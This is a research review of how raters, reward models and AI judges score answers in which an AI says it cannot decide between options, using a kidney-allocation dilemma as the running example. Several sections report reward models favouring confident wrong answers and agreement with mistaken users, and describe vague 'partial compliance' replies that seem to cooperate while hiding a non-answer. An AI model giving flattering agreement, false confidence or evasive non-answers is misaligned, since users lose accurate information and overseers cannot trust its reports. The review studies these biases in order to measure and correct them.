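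The PRISM rows are more informative because raters disliked answers that announced a firm opinion on a controversial topic and, apparently even more, answers that withheld one. They liked a neutral tone, and on abortion they favoured answers with substantive information by 11 points. This pattern fits raters who want the model to engage with the question but don't insist on a verdict.

In Community Alignment, raters did not penalize an answer for saying "it depends on you" and making no definitive recommendation. The way the answers were produced may explain the difference from PRISM. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, some of which declined to engage with topics like abortion. Community Alignment's came from one model, prompted to write four replies with diverse values, so an answer without a recommendation was probably still as useful as the other three. If so, much of the penalty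 in the other datasets may be for answers that say little of substance. Raters would then be unlikely to penalize the conditional answer to the kidney question ("if your hospital puts dependents first, choose Patient B"), and they might not penalize a conflict report that explains what would settle the matter.

These findings are all correlational, so Movva and colleagues can't be sure that any feature caused the raters' choices. They add that a model can learn from a feature even if it didn't cause those choices.

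### Balanced answers to political questions

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people respond to answers that take no side. Its dataset, PARETO, uses 200 questions from Reddit about 20 issues on which the American public is divided over values, such as gun control. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) answered the questions in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

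Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores below come from agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 is strong disagreement and 1 is strong agreement:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
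| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Defaults of the five models | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

People's approval was only 0.06 or 0.07 lower for a balanced answer than for one that agreed with them, about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. Their agreement with the separate statement "This AI response is fair" fell by 2% or less. Conservatives preferred the balanced answer to every model's default. In an evenly divided population, the balanced answer would average about 0.69 approval, compared with 0.61 for an answer that takes either side, because a partisan answer loses much more approval among opponents than it gains among supporters.

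The exceptions were abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced, and police funding, where liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. Participants gave balanced answers very low ratings in 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided answers, but those who disliked a balanced answer complained more often of false balance. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

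That participant treated an unsettled case as settled. A rater who does the same will mark down a good conflict report as evasive, and nobody could tell from the rating alone whether the fault lay in the report or in the rater's view of the issue. This is another reason to establish whether each test question is settled before anyone compares answers.

PARETO might suggest that raters would reward a conflict report on an unsettled question. There are two obstacles to reading it that way.

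First, approving of an answer is different from choosing it over another. Suppose 100 people on one side of an issue all mark "agree" for the answer that takes their side, which is 0.75 on the scale. For the balanced answer, 76 of them mark "agree" and 24 mark "neither", which averages 0.69. Those are roughly PARETO's figures. If the same people had to choose between the two answers, the 24 would pick their own side's, but the ratings don't show what the other 76 would do. The balanced answer would win 76 to 24 if they all slightly preferred it, and lose 100 to 0 if they all slightly preferred their own side's. Preference training uses choices like these, which the ratings can't supply because each participant saw only one answer per issue.

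Second, a balanced answer does not say that the model can't decide. Someone who opposes gun control can approve of the balanced answer because half of it makes a decent case for their view. The closing sentence says that reasonable people disagree, which flatters both sides. A conflict report would have to add that the model had weighed the arguments and could not choose, and a partisan might take that as a failure to recognize the better argument.

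### Advisers who admit doubt

The best evidence on the admission itself comes from research on human advisers. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind uncertainty in the advice itself, whether it was a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

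*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports that when participants had to choose between advisers, most were inclined to pick one who included uncertainty over one who offered certainty. The exception was the word "probably", which people disliked from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

Later work by the same researchers supports this finding. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested numerical forecasts with and without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one of their studies, participants more often leaned towards following the adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

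These were forecasts, which the eventual outcome would prove right or wrong, but the distinction between doubting oneself and describing an uncertain world still suggests a way to reword a conflict report. "I cannot decide between them" sounds like the adviser who is not sure, while "Your rules require you to consider both age and dependents and do not rank them" attributes the difficulty to the hospital's rules. The second wording is not a conflict report by itself, because it leaves out whether the model has a preference of its own. But a reply could give the reason first and then the admission: "Your rules do not rank age against dependents, so I have no basis for choosing between the two patients." Researchers could easily test whether raters prefer that version.

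People may also suspect that someone who declines to take a side is hiding a view. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on 11 studies in North America by Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia and colleagues. Adams says that people are sceptical of those who claim neutrality on controversial issues, and judge them about as immoral as someone with the opposing view. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, also used experiments with more than 4,000 adults to study the disadvantages of not taking sides.

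These results seem hard to reconcile with PARETO, where people who disagreed with each other approved of the same balanced answers. One possible explanation is that people expect a person, but not a chatbot, to have a view on abortion. Another is that the balanced answers presented arguments without making a claim about the model's own position. If the second explanation is right, raters are more likely to rate a conflict report poorly than a balanced answer, because a conflict report does make such a claim.

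Raters will probably differ in how they judge hedged, balanced and undecided answers. In an interview in Emory Business, *The Hidden Costs of Staying Neutral*, a researcher named Wallace describes a scale that measures how much people prefer to be neutral themselves. People who score high on it have more favourable impressions of others who are neutral. A developer who happened to recruit many of them would collect quite different preferences about conflict reports than one who recruited few.

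### When people respect a difficult decision

Admitting difficulty can also improve a decision-maker's reputation. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator in a case very like the kidney question. In one version, the administrator had one liver and two equally sick boys who needed it. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic tradeoff, because it sets one sacred value against another. In the other version, he could spend $1,000,000 on saving a boy or on equipment and salaries. This is a taboo tradeoff, because it sets a sacred value against money.

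Half the participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and half that he found it very difficult and took a long time. This table shows their average moral outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Tradeoff | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tragic (one child or another) | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| Taboo (a child or money) | 3.23 | 4.48 |

In the tragic case, participants judged Robert almost the same whichever boy he saved, but thought better of him if he had struggled with the decision. In the taboo case, where he chose between a child and money, they thought worse of him for struggling. They felt least outrage (1.51) when he quickly chose the child, and most (5.71) when he deliberated at length and chose the money.

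The kidney question is a tragic tradeoff, so this experiment is the most encouraging evidence that raters might respect a conflict report. "Give it to Patient A" could strike them as glib. However, Robert always reached a decision. Participants never judged an administrator who thought for a long time and then announced that he couldn't choose, and their respect for Robert may have depended on his deciding. The experiment also changed difficulty and speed together, so it can't show which one people cared about.

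Training would have a problem even if raters rewarded signs of struggle, because a model could earn that reward by writing "this was an agonizing choice" before any answer, decisive or not. For the same reason, the rubric gives no credit for "I have tried to weigh them".

Taboo tradeoffs carry the opposite risk. Suppose the coordinator asked whether to fund one very expensive transplant or a new dialysis unit, and the hospital's rules left the matter open. If the model reported that it could not decide between a patient and a budget, the report might be accurate and useful but still offend raters because the model had weighed the two at all. PARETO hints at this reaction. Its participants commonly complained that the answers they disliked applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which they found dehumanizing. Training on the preferences of raters like these would teach a model to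 report some real conflicts and conceal others.

The evidence for the table's result about deliberation comes mainly from one experiment from 2000, and a direct replication is hard to find. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner ran two later experiments on taboo and tragic tradeoffs, but they asked people how difficult and upsetting they found such choices themselves, not how they judged someone else's hesitation.

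This research also may not apply to AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, a choice with no right answer. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and others with another participant. Participants rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy and more rational by nearly a full standard deviation, a large difference. An AI that admits indecision therefore starts out more trusted than a person who does, though people may also expect more of it and so be more easily disappointed.

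The ratings may partly reflect effort. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, while the human advisers wrote about 65 words and suggested an amount in 33%. No condition in the experiment included an adviser who deliberately reported being unable to decide. Maier and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much people gave, despite the large difference in ratings, so high ratings are much better evidence that people liked the advice than that it affected what they did.

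### The wording of a non-answer

Raters' reactions to refusals depend heavily on how the model declines. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people, who read possibly harmful requests, each paired with one of five kinds of response. The model refused flatly, refused with an explanation, refused and suggested a safer topic, complied in full, or gave what the researchers call partial compliance.

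People liked full compliance best, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. Partial compliance was the best alternative and reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reactions depended most on whether the response matched their expectations, and their assigned motive made hardly any difference.

This could pass for good news about conflict reports, since it shows that people will accept much less than a full answer. But partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and never openly refuses. It appears to cooperate while leaving out the details that matter. The equivalent reply to the coordinator would be something like this:

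"Allocating a kidney involves many important factors, including age, medical compatibility and family circumstances. Careful consideration of each patient's situation is essential."

The rubric would give that vague reply at most one point out of three, because the reply names some considerations without saying which patient each one favours or that the model has not made a choice. A conflict report states both plainly. If raters treat the kidney question as they treated these requests, they could prefer the vague reply to both the flat refusal and the conflict report.

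Preference training may be more dangerous if it replaces conflict reports with vague answers than with decisive ones, because a developer who counted only decisive answers would not notice the change. A model could decline to choose as often as before but stop admitting that it had declined. The evidence for this is indirect, since the study concerned safety refusals and collected ratings of single responses. Zheng and colleagues also found that current reward models undervalue partial compliance, so training on their scores might not follow the human preference.

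### Testing raters on conflict reports

A developer could fill most of these gaps with a fairly simple experiment. The core comparison is the fuller conflict report against a decisive answer of similar length, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters prefer longer answers until they become repetitive. Three more comparisons would help to explain the result:

| The fuller conflict report against | What a loss for the report would suggest |
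| --- | --- |
| The stated default, with the medical match added | Raters want a choice, even one with its assumptions on show |
| The same report without "I cannot decide between them" | Raters dislike the admission itself |
| The vague reply of the same length | Raters prefer an evasion to an open non-answer |

The experiment should repeat every comparison on the settled version of the case, where a decisive answer for Patient B ought to win. Only raters whose preference changes between the two versions are distinguishing them. Raters who reject the conflict report in both generally dislike indecision. Those who prefer it in both may just be impressed by its thoroughness, and training on their choices would produce a model that reports conflicts even in settled cases.

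Half the raters could answer the question "Do the hospital's rules determine who should get the kidney?" before choosing between responses. The priming result gives some reason to expect them to choose better. If they prefer answers that report the conflict in unsettled cases and the other half do not, better instructions may solve much of the problem with little extra work.

Training can turn even a 55 to 45 preference for decisive answers into a large effect, so an experiment needs a sample large enough to detect preferences that small. For an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 780 independent comparisons, and about 2,200 for a 53 to 47 preference. The comparisons should cover many different dilemmas, because 780 people judging the same two patients would mostly show how people feel about that one case.

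## Testing a reward model for a penalty on stated doubt

A developer can test a reward model with a short script, because it scores any text, while testing raters takes hundreds of people. The reward model's bias also matters more directly than the raters' bias, because the language model is trained to increase the reward model's scores. The simplest test is to score the same answer twice, once worded plainly and once preceded by a statement of doubt.

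### The same answer with and without doubt

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on five public reward models. Three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI are near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on the language model DeBERTa. The questions all had known answers and came from four collections: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers) and BigBench (mostly reasoning tasks).

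The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a question with one correct and one wrong answer.
2. Write each answer plainly ("The answer is 12") and with doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12").
3. Have the reward model score all four versions.
4. Compare the scores with the order that a reward model capable of the task ought to produce:

correct ≥ correct with doubt ≥ wrong with doubt ≥ wrong

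Doubt makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it warns the reader. All five reward models nevertheless tended to score the plain wrong answer above the doubtful wrong one. These figures are averages over the four collections:

| Reward model | How often the doubtful wrong answer beat the plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer carried doubt |
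| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |

The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and collection was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where the doubtful wrong answer won 63% of the time.

Accuracy in the last column is how often the correct answer outscores a plain wrong one. It falls by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues write this as "22.6%" in their text but list it as points in their table. With Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a correct answer with doubt beat a plain wrong answer only 28% of the time.

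The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence than the low win rates. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if hedging lowered the score by just a hundredth of a point on every question, the hedged answer would lose every comparison with an otherwise identical one. Hedging reduces accuracy only if it lowers a correct answer's score by more than the answer gains from being correct.

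Some of that penalty may come from the doubtful version's seven extra words, which delay the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses a question about the capital of Italy to test a reward model that can score an answer as it is being written.

The plain reply "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score dipped over the first two words and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. This result comes from one question and one specially trained model, but it justifies comparing a hedge with a neutral opening of the same length.

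These were all hedged answers to checkable questions, so the results make a penalty on conflict reports plausible without measuring one.

### Taking the hedge out of the score

Fein and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't require retraining. A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. If the activations for hedged and plain answers differ mainly along one direction, removing that direction should remove the penalty.

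To find the direction, they took hundreds of questions from each collection and averaged the final-layer activations h for the hedged and plain versions separately:

p = (average h of hedged answers − average h of plain answers), scaled to length 1

They then corrected the activations of every new answer:

corrected h = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along the hedge direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. They used α = 1, which removes all of it. Suppose a hedged answer has p·h = 3, the same answer without the hedge has p·h = 0, and each unit along this direction lowers the score by 2. The hedge therefore lowers the score by 6. The correction restores those 6 points and leaves the unhedged answer's score unchanged.

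The repair nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. Across the five models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Wrong answers that express doubt now beat wrong answers that don't 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. The effect also carried over to RewardBench 2, whose questions were not used to find the direction. In 257 cases where the repair changed which answer won, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as expressing more uncertainty (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

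Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than half a point. DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, and the other four models changed by at most 0.6 points. But the repair had two drawbacks that this benchmark doesn't show.

First, the repair weakened a preference that the reward models should have. On questions they could answer, the four newer models scored the plain correct answer above the doubtful correct one about 97% of the time before the repair and about 67% of the time after it.

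Second, it sometimes shrank the whole reward scale. In one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2. Since training multiplies the odds of a good answer over a bad one by exp(gap/β), a developer who kept the same β would weaken the training of every other behaviour too.

The same method reduced biases about an answer's length and its position in a list, but it worked poorly on two others. One was scoring text differently depending on which language model's style it resembled, and the other was favoring agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models scored agreement higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced useful agreement. In AllenAI's model on GSM8K, agreement with users who corrected the reward model's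 mistakes fell from 96% to 28%, while agreement with users who were wrong rose from 76% to 89%.

Conflict reports could be more like agreement than like hedging. Whether a conflict report is good depends on the case, just as whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right. Removing an "indecision" direction from a reward model might stop it from penalizing conflict reports on unsettled questions, but could equally stop it from penalizing them on settled ones.

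### Correcting confidence during training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar bias with numerical confidence. They took pairs of better and worse answers from the original RewardBench, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, and compared how reward models scored the same answer with high confidence (7 to 10) and low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favoured high confidence, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. Language models also reported high confidence more often after preference training than before.

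Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on four versions of each pair, so that it learns to favour high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. It minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

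The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states none. An answer that scores −1 gets a reward of −3 with full confidence and 1 with none.

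Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. These are the results for the language model Llama 3 8B, with the first two columns from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and the last from MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation out of 10:

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 17.3 points | 76.4% | 8.00 |
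| PPO-M | 12.1 points | 77.1% | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 points | 77.0% | 7.87 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, this model scored slightly lower with either correction (14.1 and 13.7) than with standard training (14.6).

A weakness of PPO-C's formula is that training to the optimum would leave no incentive to state intermediate confidence, such as 60%. An answer with zero confidence always earns m, and the reward changes linearly as confidence rises. The best strategy is therefore to state full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below.

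Both corrections have a more basic problem with conflict reports, because PPO-M treats the chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C treats a high-scoring answer the same way. If raters chose "Give it to Patient A" over a conflict report, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer that decisive answer with "Confidence: 9" attached. The corrections can make confidence match the reward model's scores, but they can't correct a reward model that scores the wrong answers highly.

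### Doubt that a reward model may favour

Reward models do not necessarily penalize every expression of doubt. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each reason by editing the answers. If the proposed reason was "states its uncertainty", they added such a statement to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it.

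For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they looked for features that passed this test in cases where the model had disagreed with human raters. Their final list of six includes "assertive decisiveness", as expected from the earlier findings, but also "credibility through quantified uncertainty", such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast. A broader list of 15 tendencies in the same model includes favouring answers that point out uncertainty, ambiguity or missing information before giving a definitive answer.

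This evidence is limited because the two lists come from 50 and 100 pairs of answers and don't show how much each feature adds to the score. In the main evaluation on this reward model, fewer than half of the proposed reasons passed both edits. Still, the pattern resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people marked human advisers down for being "not sure" but not for giving a range. A conflict report that names the missing rule might therefore score better than one that only says "I cannot decide".

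He and colleagues regarded quantified uncertainty as a superficial cue and trained the reward model to rely on it less. They inserted each cue into rejected answers and kept only pairs in which the chosen answer lacked it. That makes sense for empty displays of precision, but a reward model trained on examples where quantified uncertainty appears only in rejected answers could also learn to penalize accurate statements of it. A developer should therefore repeat the doubt test after any such training.

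Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, used questions more like the kidney one. They had GPT-4o answer value-laden questions, such as whether family is important, and reword each answer in confident and less confident styles. Two reward models and four AI judges then chose between answers that took the same stance. The researchers describe the result inconsistently. In the results section they report a preference for confident wording specifically in GPT-4.1-Mini, but in the discussion they write that five of the six models lean towards verbose and confident answers. On either reading, the evidence of a penalty is less uniform than for factual questions. Every answer also took a side, so the study tested hedged answers but not reports of unresolved conflict.

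### A direct test on conflict reports

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares how reward models score reports of unresolved conflict and decisive answers. In the nearest test of answers that make no choice, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, sometimes without the passage needed to answer them. When the passage was missing, abstaining counted as better than attempting an answer.

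Length was a serious problem because abstentions are usually much shorter than answers. Ministral-8B, a language model that Franzone and colleagues used to score answers, picked the better answer 59.3% of the time. Training it on the legal pairs as written raised this only to 61.9%, while training it on pairs rewritten to have similar lengths raised it to 81.8%. These abstentions reported missing evidence, which a better search could supply, so we can infer little from this result about how the model would score reports of unresolved conflicts. But it shows that a test on such reports has to control for length.

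**Choosing the cases.** The test needs about 400 different dilemmas on topics such as organs, scholarships, housing and staff rotas. Each should be paired with a settled version, as the kidney question is. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates moral conflict from indifference, and the test should do the same by leaving out cases where the choice hardly matters. People who will not see the replies should confirm which version of each dilemma is settled.

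**Writing the replies.** All the main replies can share the same text except for one sentence. For the kidney question, the shared text could be:

"The kidney suits both patients equally well, and your rules require you to consider both age and dependents. Age favours Patient A, and having children favours Patient B. [One sentence goes here.] Your ethics committee could set a rule for weighing age against dependents."

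| Reply | Sentence inserted |
| --- | --- |
| Conflict report | "I cannot decide between them." |
| Decisive answer | "I would choose Patient A." |
| Balanced answer | "Reasonable people disagree about this." |
| Refusal | "I will not recommend anyone." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but probably Patient A." |
| Neutral opening | "In answer to your question, Patient A." |

The first four sentences have five words each and the last two have seven, so length and detail can't explain a difference in scores within either group. A seventh reply, "I would choose Patient A" on its own, shows how much brevity lowers the score. Each sentence should appear in several wordings across the dilemmas, in case a reward model reacts to a particular phrase. Dickerson and colleagues took a similar precaution when they reworded their coin-flip option to fit different definitions of indecision.

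A coin toss should determine whether the decisive answer names Patient A or Patient B. Scoring both and comparing the conflict report with whichever scored higher would be a mistake. If all three replies were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the conflict report would score highest only a third of the time, which would look like a penalty.

**Reading the results.** On the unsettled dilemmas, each kind of penalty would leave a different pattern if it acted alone:

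| Penalty on | Conflict report v. decisive | Balanced v. decisive | Refusal v. decisive | Hedged v. neutral opening | Short v. full decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitting indecision | Loses | Even | Even | Even | Even |
| Making no choice | Loses | Loses | Loses | Even | Even |
| Refusing | Even | Even | Loses | Even | Even |
| Hedging words | Even | Even | Even | Loses | Even |
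| Brevity | Even | Even | Even | Even | Loses |

Actual reward models will probably show a mixture of penalties. Suppose that, when compared with the decisive answer, the conflict report won 30% of the time, the balanced answer 48%, and the refusal 10%, while the hedged answer won 49% of its comparisons with the neutral opening. The reward model would be penalizing refusals heavily, admissions of indecision substantially, and hedging words and balanced answers only slightly. Rewording the conflict report might then help more than removing a hedge direction.

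**How precise the test is.** With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. A measured rate of 45% would be barely distinguishable from an even split, but 30% would be unmistakable. This assumes 400 separate dilemmas. If someone wrote 40 and made ten versions of each by changing names and ages, the margin could be as wide as 15 points, because the ten versions might all give the same result.

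The test should report the average difference in score as well as the win rate, because training amplifies the difference. At β = 0.1, training lowers a conflict report's odds by a factor of about 7 if it scores 0.2 below the decisive answer, and by a factor of about 22,000 if it scores 1 below. The win rate would be zero in both cases. Raw differences aren't comparable between reward models, however. In Fein and colleagues' data, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 was 2.8 for AllenAI's model and 20.2 for one of Skywork's. Dividing each difference by the model's average gap gives a fairer comparison.

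Templates are artificial, so a second stage should use replies that language models wrote. The editing method of He and colleagues suits this stage. A researcher would add "I cannot decide between them" to replies that lack it, removing any choice, and replace that sentence with a choice in replies that have it. If the first edit lowers the score and the second raises it, the penalty isn't a product of the template.

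Suppose conflict reports win 35% of comparisons on unsettled dilemmas and 5% on their settled twins. The reward model distinguishes the two but scores conflict reports too low overall. Removing an indecision direction, or adding a constant to the score of every conflict report, might raise the rates to 60% and 20%. The developer would then have to decide whether getting more honest reports of conflict on unsettled dilemmas justifies getting some false ones on settled dilemmas. If conflict reports win 35% in both versions, adding a constant won't help, because the reward model isn't responding to whether the rules settle the question. It would need new training pairs that teach it the difference.

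## How reward models and AI judges score answers when people disagree

A reward model that doesn't distinguish settled questions from unsettled ones will still score one answer above another, and an AI judge told to pick a winner will usually pick one. Researchers can test whether these systems detect open questions by checking whether their scores reflect disagreement among human raters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement between raters in two public datasets. (They are a different team from the Zhang, Sleight and colleagues who stress-tested model specifications.) In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or say that they slightly or significantly preferred one answer. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers from 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted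 a pair as divisive if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive.

Developers usually treat such disagreement as noise and train on the majority's choice. To find out whether it was noise, Zhang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs and labelled the causes, sometimes several per pair. These were the most common:

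| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of this disagreement is about taste, and none of the study's ten categories covers a conflict of values like the one in the kidney question. The results are therefore weak evidence of how raters feel about conflict reports. They show whether a scoring system detects that people disagree about which answer in a pair is better.

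### Reward models predict a winner anyway

In theory, a small gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for two answers should indicate that people disagree about which is better, at least if the model was trained on every rater's vote. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap is zero when raters split evenly.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, some on majority choices and some on every vote, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs of answers from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, gave the two answers in a pair scores that differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters strongly disagreed, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for an agreed tie.

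In MultiPref, training the Bradley–Terry model on every vote made it less confident about everything but no better at picking out the pairs that divided people. The average probability it gave its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector here was the gap between the two answers' scores, with a small gap taken as a sign of disagreement. Ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, including two much larger public models, Nemotron (0.400) and Skywork (0.494). These values are below 0.5, so the gaps tended to be slightly larger on the divisive pairs.

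Training amplifies these gaps even when the raters had no preference. When raters agreed that two answers were tied, the reward model still gave its preferred answer a 66% chance of being the better one. At β = 0.1, that is enough for training to multiply the preferred answer's odds by about 760. So even if raters thought a conflict report and a decisive answer were equally good, training could nearly eliminate one of them. Which one would depend on what else the reward model had learned to favour, and most reward models tested for a penalty on stated doubt had one.

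### Predicting the spread of opinion

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose is a reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a variance σ². The reward is then a bell curve, not a single point. The difference between answers A and B is another bell curve, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

where ρ allows for the fact that people tend to judge similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers base ρ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the whole distribution of raters' verdicts.

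Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of raters will prefer A, 2% will prefer B and the rest will call a tie. If both are 2, it predicts that 57% will prefer A and 30% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same one-point gap in both cases.

To detect disagreement, the researchers compute |μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)), with λ tuned on separate data, and treat low values as divisive. They also trained a model on HelpSteer2 that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, and treated an answer as divisive if it was likely to get both 1s and 5s. Accuracy below is how often the model preferred the same answer as a rater:

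| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model detects disagreement better without losing accuracy. An earlier version, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse on both measures, so letting raters say they have no favourite seems worthwhile. But even the best result, 0.648, is modest, since the detector still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

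Conflict reports pose a further difficulty because disagreement among raters isn't the same as indecision. The predicted variance should be large if half the raters insist on Patient A and half on Patient B, but small if every rater is torn and calls a tie, so the model would treat the second case as an agreed tie. It would flag the hospital committee that splits seven to five but miss the coordinator who can't decide. A developer looking for unsettled cases would need to check for both high variance and agreed ties, then rule out ties between two answers that say the same thing.

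### AI judges and divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested an AI judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard. The judge could declare a tie. This is how often it named a winner instead:

| What the raters thought | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

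In MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed on which answer was better. The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. The judge named a winner somewhat less often when raters disagreed, but not when they disagreed strongly. In both datasets, it named a winner less often when raters agreed on a tie, so it wasn't simply ignoring the tie option.

The kinds of answers that won are more informative about conflict reports. The researchers took answers to prompts with several valid readings from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that models shouldn't simply comply with, and had a judge score each answer out of 10. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

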